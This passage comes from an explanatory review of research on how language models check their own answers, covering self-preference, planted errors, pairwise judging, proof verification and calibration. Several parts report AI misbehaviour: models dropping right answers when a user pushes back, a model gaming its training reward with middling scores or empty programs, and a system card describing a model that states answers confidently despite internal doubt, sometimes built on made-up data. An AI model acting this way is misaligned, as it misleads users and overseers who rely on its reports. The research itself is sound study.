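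The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told the source of each one. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. This figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A second analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

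Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Chae and colleagues described some selections to the judge as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The average score was about 4.9 for selections labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges showed this pattern.

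The experiment separates the effect of believed authorship from the effects of wording and quality. The task has no wrong selections, so the experiment can't show that the label would make a model accept an error. Labels also can't explain the results of Lu and colleagues or of Jin and colleagues, who did not tell their checkers who had written an answer.

### Does the visible reasoning mislead the judge?

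*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared models judging answers they had just written with models acting as outside judges. The share of answers that passed was similar in both cases when the judge could see the reasoning, but it differed significantly when the reasoning was hidden. Seeing the reasoning therefore seems to have influenced the verdict more than whether the judge had written the answer, as we would expect if the answer itself anchors the judge.

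In Jin and colleagues' medical audit, by contrast, models usually repeated their errors even when they couldn't see their first answer. Anchoring on that answer can't explain those repeats, although the temperature-zero settings may have made them more common.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested when a model notices unsupported information it has been given. Madiraju started with school word problems and added to each a statement that nothing in the problem supported. Some of the statements could be used in a calculation. For example, one problem originally had no prices, and the added text gave a selling price of $3 per item and a question about the total in dollars. Other statements were useless for answering the question, such as that the character was born in Ohio.

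With the statement about Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. With the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. Across four models with up to 26 billion parameters, the share of replies calling the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the statement was usable. The smallest Gemma model had the largest drop, from 85.3% to 55.3%. Madiraju interprets this to mean that models check whether they have enough material to produce an answer more reliably than they check whether the source supports that material.

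Using the price is reasonable, because a user who says "given that" normally wants the model to accept what follows. Madiraju acknowledges this and notes that the main test never told the models to reject unsupported statements. The test therefore measures only their default behavior and can't show that they would fail if asked to check.

A smaller test with one Gemma model avoids this problem. The test either changed a number partway through a chain of reasoning, so that it contradicted the original problem, or deleted the number. Near the end of the chain, the model recovered the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% of the time after a change. A missing number forces the model to do the calculation, but the model can check a wrong number against the problem only if it recognizes that a check is needed.

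The pattern did not hold when the models judged solutions. They read solutions with either a deleted step or an invented supporting fact, and decided whether the answer followed. The largest model rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact and 4.7% of those with a deleted step, although Madiraju had expected the models to be more lenient towards invented facts. The smaller models either accepted nearly every solution or showed no difference between the two kinds.

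Overall, the judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. These rates overstate how often they accepted invalid reasoning, because a reader can often fill in a missing step and the judges only had to decide whether the answer followed. The judges never compared their own solutions with those of other models, so the experiment can't show whether they are more lenient towards their own. It is evidence about what models overlook in any text.

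Madiraju tried to fix the problem by telling the smallest Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. The model's accuracy on answerable questions instead fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it became less likely to reject self-contradictory questions. This test used only one prompt and one small model.

### Errors a model can correct but leaves alone

If a model corrects an error in one setting but not in another, missing knowledge can't be the reason. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same wrong text either in the model's own response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered in a new turn. In one example, the wrong text gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model added nothing when the text was in its own response, but explained that the answer was 2 when the text was in the user's message.

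Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no reasoning mode or had it turned off. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they reached the right answer. In the last column, the word "Wait" followed the error in the model's own response.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own response | Own response plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
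| 1,313 school word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| 448 harder mathematics problems | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. This is the relative drop in accuracy when the error moves from the user's message to the model's response, not the share of their own errors that models fail to correct. On the school problems, for example, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 18.3%, a relative drop of 79%. Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

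This is the clearest evidence that models can fail to correct errors they are able to correct. The same wrong text is visible in both conditions, so the difference can't come from missing knowledge, a preference for certain wording, or anchoring on a visible answer. But moving the error into the user's message also makes the model start a new response. As Tsui notes, the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of who appears to have written the error.

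Tsui then shifted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B towards the pattern that occurs when the error is in a user's message. This raised the model's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so the word seems to trigger corrections in some other way.

Results with planted errors are weak evidence of how many real errors a model could correct. Tsui also took real errors made by three small models and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of those corrections may have come just from having another try. The models may have missed the other nine-tenths or so because they lacked the necessary knowledge.

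In Tsui's tests, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did not show the same blind spot, so the 64.5% figure does not apply to them. They corrected planted errors about as often in their own responses as in a user's message, and sometimes more often. When the error was in its own response, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on, averaged over the three problem sets.

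Tsui traces the difference to training examples. In five common training sets for models without reasoning, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them about mathematics, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Part of the reduction came from the model becoming less accurate when the error was in the user's message, but its accuracy when the error was in its own response also rose, from 1.9% to 36.3% on the school problems.

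This does not necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models seldom change a wrong first answer. A planted error can be one the model would easily recognise, whereas its own wrong answer has already passed any checks it made along the way. In VisualSwap, reasoning models often failed after writing that they would look again, but that task also required more than rereading the text, because the evidence of the error was in the image.

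### Abandoning a right answer

Models can also be too ready to reject their own answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models classification questions and then challenged each answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points.

Models changed 27.3% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 57.3% when asked "I don't think so, are you sure?" The added words contain no evidence about the question, so the difference measures how much the models deferred to a user who disagreed. The experiment can't show whether a model re-examined its answer before changing it.

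All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its initial answers were right, so in every 100 questions it changed about 9 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and it would have fallen by nearly 6 even if every change to a wrong answer had produced the right one.

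As in VisualSwap, every answer in Tsui's benchmark starts out wrong, so the success of "Wait" doesn't show that adding it to every answer would raise accuracy.

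## Which changes make a self-check work?

To tell right answers from wrong ones, a self-check needs evidence that the first attempt lacked. Adding "Wait" or asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about the problem. A better question can sometimes get the missing evidence from the same model, training can teach the model what errors look like, and a tool can supply a result from outside the model.

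### Asking about the difference between two answers

Jin and colleagues found that small vision-language models approved 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images, so they designed a replacement check called MirageCheck. It uses the same model, without further training, in several separate conversations, and rechecks only the answers the model has already approved.

Suppose the question asks which lung contains a white patch on a chest X-ray, and the model has answered "the left". MirageCheck first has the model answer again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time it says "the right". Three stages follow:

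1. Contrast: the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. X-rays normally carry a letter marking one side of the patient, so it might ask whether the patch is on the side marked L.
2. Measure: in a fresh conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records that the patch is on the side marked L.
3. Bind: the model sees the record and the two answers, but not the image. The answers are in random order, with no sign of which came first. It picks the one that the record supports.

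Here the record supports the answer "the left", so MirageCheck keeps the approval. If the record had put the patch on the right, MirageCheck would have withdrawn the approval.

The second answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote. On two of the datasets, counting it as a vote left accuracy at 63.0%. Using the recorded observation to choose between the answers raised accuracy to 64.3% and lowered the false acceptance rate from 63.2% to 48.3%.

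Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best rival method, in which the model writes down what it sees before it reads the proposed answer. Their results by model match this figure, falling from 59.4% to 44.8%. Their results by dataset show a fall of 19.4 points, although the average should be the same, and they do not explain the difference.

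In the results by model, MirageCheck lowers average false acceptance to 45%, from 71% with the plain self-check. It also lowers true acceptance from about 81% to 64%, so it rejects over a third of right answers. In the sample where 41.2% of all answers were right, these average rates imply that only about 50% of the answers MirageCheck accepts would be right, compared with 44% to 45% for the plain check. The verifier gain therefore rises from about 3 points to 9.

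On one dataset, MirageCheck withdrew about 44% of the approvals of wrong answers and 19% of the approvals of right ones. Rejecting more answers at random would not produce this gain, because it would remove the same share of both. The study's random control was described as rejecting equally often, but it withdrew only about 9% of approvals, so it is a weaker comparison than described. Another check, which takes much less compute, withdraws an approval whenever one fresh answer disagrees with the first. It lowered false acceptance on the same dataset from 72% to 65%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40%.

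Removing any one stage made the results worse. Letting the model see the two competing answers while it examined the image raised false acceptance by 3 points, which supports hiding them. The full procedure averaged 9.17 model calls per question on the two datasets with complete records.

The remaining errors have several sources. If both answers are wrong, the difference between them may be unrelated to the correct one. If the model misplaces the patch in the Measure stage, the Bind stage will pick the wrong answer because it has no access to the image. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck approved fewer wrong answers but was slightly worse overall than the plain check at telling right answers from wrong ones. Withdrawing an approval also doesn't produce the right answer, which is why accuracy in the correction loop stayed at about 41%.

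### Comparing solutions in pairs

For mathematics and code, a model can compare two solutions instead of rating one at a time. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that judged their own solutions.

A judge that scores solutions one at a time needs a stable idea of what an 8 out of 10 means. A comparison doesn't. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of contests, each solution has a strength u, and the chance that A beats B is

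1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

Adding 5 to every strength leaves all of these chances unchanged, so only the differences matter. This explains why comparing pairs doesn't require a common scale, but experiments are needed to show whether isolated scores actually go wrong.

One programming problem in *V1* was to assign elements to groups by divisibility. Four of Qwen3-4B's 16 solutions were correct. When the model scored each solution alone, it gave 12 of the 16 a 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared solutions directly, it preferred a faster one that was correct. On another problem, only one of 16 solutions was correct. The correct solution scored 8 alone, while a wrong one scored 10, but the correct one won its direct comparisons. These are selected examples, though they resemble Buvanesh and colleagues' finding that a wrong solution scored 10 alone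 and 2.6 in groups of four.

Singh and colleagues compared 16 solutions using 16, 32 or 48 model calls, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Their method first gives every solution a minimum number of opponents, then pairs solutions with similar results, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. In each comparison, the model scores both solutions from 1 to 10, and a larger difference gives the result more weight. If a solution wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7, the win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss 1/9. Its overall score is (6/9) / (6/9 + 1/9), or about 0.86.

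With 16 solutions per problem, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the 165 programming problems in CodeContests was 66.1% when it scored each solution alone and 73.3% when it compared solutions in pairs, a difference of 12 problems. On the 30 problems in the 2025 HMMT set, pairwise comparison raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 6.7 for Qwen3-4B, or only three problems and two. For each of 300 real software faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight of its own repairs by reading only the fault report and the proposed changes. It fixed 33.3% of the faults with pairwise comparison, 28.3% with isolated scores and 26.3% by always taking the first repair.

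Isolated scoring also uses fewer model calls, so the fairest comparison gives both methods the same total number of calls. With 64 calls per problem for generating and judging, Qwen3-4B solved about 45% of the programming problems when it compared answers in pairs and 33% when it scored each answer alone. Which answers were paired mattered less. On one benchmark of 131 problems, the tournament led to about five more correct solutions than random pairing with the same number of comparisons.

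Comparing two solutions produces a winner even when both are wrong, so it can reduce selection loss but can't show whether to trust the winner. It is also unlikely to expose a mistake that both solutions share. Above all, the method needs a correct solution among the candidates, and the gains were largest on problems that the model had often failed but sometimes solved. On roughly the hardest third of problems in one programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 40.2% for a single answer to 63.9%.

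Some of the weakness of ordinary scores comes from rounding. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts at command-line tasks by a range of AI agents, so it did not test self-verification. With ordinary scores, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. The paper replaced the single most likely score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each. If a model gives a 60% chance to 15 and 40% to 16, the result is 15.4 instead of 15. As the number of score levels rose from one to 20, the share of comparisons in which the judge scored the successful attempt higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging needs no extra model calls, but it can only recover a preference already present in the model's probabilities.

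### Rewarding a model for admitting its errors

Training can change a model's ability to find errors, which better questions leave unchanged. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find flaws in proofs, including its own. Before this training, the model tended to label its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found the errors.

Training began with the verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs of competition problems as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. Given a problem and a proof but no reference solution, the verifier listed any flaws and scored the proof. If it used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

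A verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while pointing to a flaw that doesn't exist. Similarly, in *AdvancedMathBench*, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rested on the wrong objection. To discourage invented flaws, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. Because training rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the same meta-verifier, some of this increase would be expected even if the reports had not improved.

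The researchers then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the model gives itself and m the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment, the reward is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

The table assumes that the meta-verifier gives the assessment its top rating, m = 1.

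| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the model earns more reward for admitting it than for claiming success, but much more for repairing the proof. The model therefore has a reason to look for errors before it finishes, but not for errors that the verifier would miss, since it earns full reward for a wrong proof that the verifier accepts.

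As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check the flaws it reported. If repeated analyses found no genuine flaw, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human markers entirely. They say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

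The finished model writes and checks proofs by itself. On the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing an analysis each time. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the analyses and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until one proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Each round produces 512 revised proofs, which would require 32,768 checks if each proof were also checked 64 times.

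Mathematicians graded the proofs that the model rated highest. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

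These results are strong evidence that training can make self-checks useful on proofs. For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs, but this is not a measured false acceptance rate, and there were only four such problems. The contest scores also combine the benefits of checking proofs and of writing thousands of them. In another experiment, on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, the proofs the model rated highest were better than its average proof, but the researchers' own verifier judged them.

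A badly designed reward can make both solving and checking worse. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to write programs and compare them in pairs, using test results to decide which programs were correct. Under a simple reward for accurate scores, the model learned to give every program a middling score, which was never very wrong. They fixed this by giving no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the correct value on a scale from 0 to 1. When training included pairs of wrong programs, the model could write empty programs that were easy to recognise as wrong, so they used only pairs with at least one correct program.

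With this training and pairwise selection, Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% on one programming benchmark, compared with 47.4% for a version trained and tested with isolated scores. Its first answers also scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher across three benchmarks than those of a version trained only on solving. Kang and colleagues similarly found that, with reflection, the gain from training came mostly from better first answers.

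### Using self-checks to choose training data

DeepSeekMath-V2 needed mathematicians to score proofs at the start. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested whether a model could improve using only its own judgments. They gave Qwen3 models questions without answers, had them write eight solutions to each, and trained each model on the solutions it accepted.

The acceptance test had three parts. In the first, the model read a solution, guessed what question it answered, and compared this guess with the real question. In the second, it looked for errors of fact or logic, and in the third, it judged whether the solution was correct. The model repeated each part five times, and a single negative verdict excluded the solution.

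The table shows accuracy in percent on two mathematics competitions, averaged over ten runs. For the "checks at test time" columns, Lee and Liang did not train the model and used the same acceptance test to choose among eight answers to each problem.

| Model | AIME 2026, original | AIME 2026, after training | AIME 2026, checks at test time | HMMT 2025, original | HMMT 2025, after training | HMMT 2025, checks at test time |
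|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.7 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 69.3 | 68.0 | 39.3 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 10 points in every case, so self-checks can help. The abstract reports a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics for Qwen3-4B, but that is the sum of the gains on the two competitions, which average 8.4 points.

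The quality of the check mattered. Replacing the three-part test with a plain question about whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, reduced Qwen3-4B's average gain in mathematics from 8.4 to 4.9 points. In programming, training on checked solutions improved the model, but training on all the solutions without a check made it worse than before. Lee and Liang compared several settings on the same test problems, so the gains for the best setting may be slightly too high.

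Self-checks are well suited to choosing training data because the model doesn't have to answer every question. A strict check that rejects many right solutions wastes computation, but it can still leave a cleaner set of examples. If the 15 rounds of judgment were independent, and each passed 98% of right solutions and 80% of wrong ones, 74% of right solutions would survive all 15 rounds, compared with fewer than 4% of wrong ones. Real judgments by one model are much less independent, so more wrong solutions would get through. A check that is too strict can also leave too few examples to learn from, which happened when the models wrote few solutions per question.

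The trained model needs only one call per problem, because the checking is done while preparing the training data. Using the same checks at test time can take 168 calls per problem. Eight calls write the solutions, and checking each solution takes up to 20 more. The first part of the test takes two calls, and the other two parts take one each.

Errors that the model consistently approves end up in the training data. Lee and Liang warn that training on them could reinforce systematic mistakes and make the model more confident in them. The table also does not compare the checks with a majority vote over the same eight answers, so it can't show that the checks worked better than a vote.

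### Training a model to decide when to look again

*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much the wording of a self-check matters for questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered each question, judged its answer, and tried again if it rejected that answer. Across five yes/no prompts for the judgment, final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% on VQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The best prompt for VQA was not the best for questions about tables.

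Having the model write its own checking questions did not help. Accuracy on tables fell from 53.7% with one question to 52.1% with two and 51.4% with three, and also fell on the other two benchmarks. The model that misread the picture also wrote and answered the questions, so each question was another chance to make a mistake. MirageCheck also has the model write a question, but only after two answers differ, so that the question can address the difference.

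Zhu and colleagues then trained a system called MOTIVE, which prompts the model with five fixed yes/no questions about its answer and averages the probabilities of "yes". If the average reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model is given its earlier answer and the verdicts, and tries again, up to a set limit. During training, the researchers used answer keys to reward probabilities that were high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and subtracted a small penalty for each extra attempt.

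MOTIVE justifies averaging its five judgments with the same variance formula that gives the effective number of votes. If the judgments' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five are worth about 1.7 independent ones. But the argument assumes that each judgment is right on average, which leaves out the bias that Buvanesh and colleagues found in repeated judgments. Averaging can't remove that bias, so MOTIVE's training on answer keys has to correct it.

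Zhu and colleagues report that MOTIVE beat other self-checking and self-correction methods on five benchmarks with three small models, and that it needed fewer extra attempts. It takes less compute than MirageCheck because each of its five judgments is a single yes or no, but it needs training questions with known answers. When the system reaches its limit on attempts, it returns the last answer even if that answer failed the check. A second attempt uses the same image and model, so the model may still miss an object that it consistently overlooks, just as it may when a user asks it to look again.

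### Running code

When a model checks its answer by running a program, the program computes the result, so errors in the model's own arithmetic can't affect it. If the answer is that a certain formula always gives a prime number, for example, a program can test thousands of cases quickly and with little compute.

A program only tests the cases it covers. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a test of the first forty values would support the claim that the expression is always prime. At n = 40 it equals 41², which is not prime. A program can also faithfully implement a misread problem and so correctly answer a different question from the one asked.

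Software tests have the same limits. The slow program that Qwen3-4B scored 10 out of 10 in *V1* passed the examples in the problem and failed only on large inputs. Kwok and colleagues describe a task in which an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database, then compared the two outputs. In the failed attempt, the agent also ran code, but it created a new database and never tested the requirement that both queries return the same results on the real one.

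### Formal proof

A formal proof checker removes the uncertainty about individual steps. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, statements and proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement as written follows from its assumptions, barring an unlikely fault in Lean itself. The false acceptance rate is therefore practically zero, far lower than any model judge's. However, someone has to write every step in a form that Lean can check, including steps that a mathematician would skip.

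Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In the HMMT problem that gpt-oss-20b often got wrong, many of its solutions assumed that x, y and z were greater than 1, not just positive. If a model wrote that assumption into the formal statement, Lean would accept a proof that xyz equals 576, because this is true when all three numbers are greater than 1. The answer to the original problem is 1/576. Definitions can also make a formal statement differ from what its author meant. With Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 instead of −2, so Lean will accept a proof that n − 5 is never negative.

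A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original one. That is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, unless the statement depends on a long chain of new definitions.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, makes this a practical problem. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the manuscripts, and many but not all come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

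If a manuscript has a Lean proof, readers can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim in the text, and on whether the result is new and interesting, which Lean doesn't assess. Otherwise, they have to check the whole argument. Another model can help, but even GPT-5.5 accepted about 27% of the wrong university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, and research-level arguments may be harder to judge. The release is too recent for independent mathematicians to have reviewed the whole collection, so the number of correct results is still unknown.

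### Cropping and measuring images

Image tools can give a model information it didn't get from its first look. A crop shows small details at a higher resolution, and a program can measure a distance or count pixels more exactly than a model can estimate them. In Lau and colleagues' tests on laboratory images, such tools more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score, but runs with tools used at least ten times as many tokens as direct answers.

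A program can't confirm by itself that the model has chosen the right thing to measure. Suppose a model has to find the length of a DNA fragment from its position on a gel, but selects the neighbouring band. The program will measure that band's position to the nearest pixel, and this precision may make the wrong answer more convincing. Similarly, if a model first looks in the wrong corner of a screenshot, cropping to that corner removes the target from view.

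Even showing a model the right region of an image may not be enough to make a self-check work. In Jin and colleagues' tests, giving models the one coordinate that settled a question helped more reliably than cropping the image to the relevant structure. That coordinate came from human annotations, so the tests show that a correct measurement helps, but not that a model can make one itself. A user can partly check a model's measurement by having the tool draw its box or line on the image, because it is often easier to see that a line is on the wrong band than to measure the right one.

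## Can a self-check show which answers to distrust?

A system that can't correct a wrong answer may still withhold it. In selective answering, the system gives each answer a confidence score, returns the answers that score above a threshold, and leaves the rest for a person. This only requires that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a self-check's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model's three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong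 answers tend to score higher. If the system returned only answers scoring above 0.75, it would return two, both right. With a threshold of 0.55, it would return four, one of them wrong.

A check that only accepts or rejects is a score with two values, so its AUROC is (1 + T − F)/2 if ties count as half. That is about 0.55 for the average self-check in Jin and colleagues' medical audit and 0.76 for GPT-5.5's verdicts on university-level proofs.

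### A second pass or the model's own probabilities

A model's probabilities provide a confidence score without extra computation, so a self-check is worth a second pass only if it ranks answers better than they do. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether it does on five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

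A program chose each model's answer from the given options instead of having the model write one. For each option, it calculated the probability the model assigned to the text, averaged over the text's fragments, and took the option with the highest average as the answer. The program then showed the model the question and this answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The self-check score was the model's probability of replying "True" instead of "False".

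Phalod compared this with two scores from the first pass, one based on the average probability per fragment and the other on the total probability of the whole option. If two options each have five fragments and one is 32 times as probable as the other, the total gives the more probable option a confidence of 97%. The average takes the fifth root of the ratio, which is 2, and gives only 67%. Confidence based on the average therefore depends partly on how long the options are, which may help explain why it ranked answers so poorly on ARC-Challenge.

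The table shows the AUROC of each score.

| Model | ARC: self-check | ARC: average | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
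| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the self-check beat the total-probability score on ARC-Challenge, 0.886 to 0.753, but lost to it on TruthfulQA, 0.667 to 0.742. These comparisons are slightly uneven because the self-check judged answers chosen by average probability, while the total-probability score ranked answers chosen by total probability. Only the self-check and the average-probability score were compared on the same answers.

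Qwen2.5-7B would be wrong on 39.8% of ARC questions if it answered all of them, and on 12.1% if it answered only the half with the highest self-check scores. If at most 10% of its answers could be wrong, it would be able to answer 46.3% of the questions using the self-check and 33.4% using the total-probability score. But on TruthfulQA, the same limit would let it answer 0.3% using the self-check and 11.8% using the total-probability score.

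Phalod suggests that a model may detect fragile reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood. If a model has learned a popular misconception, it will probably use it both to answer the question and to check the answer. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains an interpretation. Some of the gain on ARC-Challenge may also come from how the program chose answers. Picking an option by its average probability can produce errors that the model would not make if asked directly, and asking the model whether the answer is correct could catch those errors.

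TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model answered about 28% of the ARC questions correctly, close to guessing among four options, so their inability to check their answers is unsurprising. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's self-check usually scored wrong answers above right ones. On the same benchmark, a prompt that presented the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. None of the models wrote out reasoning before giving a verdict, so the results may not hold for self-checks that include reasoning.

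### Stated confidence on images

Many commercial models give users text without the underlying probabilities, so users often have to ask the model how confident it is. The model usually replies with a percentage. AUROC does not measure whether these percentages are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured calibration in vision-language models. They sorted each model's answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer but gets 60% right has a calibration error of 0.30.

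Most of the models were badly overconfident. On MathVision's competition problems, GPT-4.1 was right 43.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.535. If it was overconfident in every confidence band, its average stated confidence was about 96%. OpenAI's o3, which can manipulate images as part of its reasoning, was the best calibrated, with an error of 0.111 on MathVision and 0.047 on MMMU-Pro. Its greater accuracy explains little of this difference, since o1 was nearly as accurate on MMMU-Pro (70.4% against 73.7%) but had a calibration error of 0.245.

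Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. But they tested only two such models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and o4-mini's calibration error on MathVision was still 0.327.

They also gave models the same content as either a picture or text, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text, probably because it made more errors on the images without becoming much less confident. Users who find a model's stated confidence reliable on text therefore can't assume it is reliable on images. o3 again differed, and its overall calibration error was slightly lower on images (0.037) than on text (0.081).

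Selective answering requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, which even good calibration would not guarantee. A model that is right on 90 of 100 questions and assigns 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which ten answers are wrong. Even when ratings do separate better answers from worse ones, most of the highly rated answers can still be wrong, as in Lau and colleagues' tests on laboratory images.

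### Sounding sure while unsure

A model can give an overconfident answer even when it has found a reason to doubt it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes using automated summaries of summaries to inspect more than a million transcripts from the model's training. The inspection found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had decided on internally.

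The card's key findings don't include the number of cases. The model was still changing during training, so the released version may do this more or less often. But before release, users inside and outside Anthropic similarly reported that the model made overconfident claims, sometimes based on data it had made up, and later retracted them. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, reviewed a draft of the card against internal records and judged that the draft understated measurements of this pattern. Anthropic revised the draft and says it plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

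Internal users also saw Claude Opus 5 repeatedly recheck answers it had already verified. This did not prevent overconfident claims, so a visible series of checks does not mean that the model's final confidence is justified.

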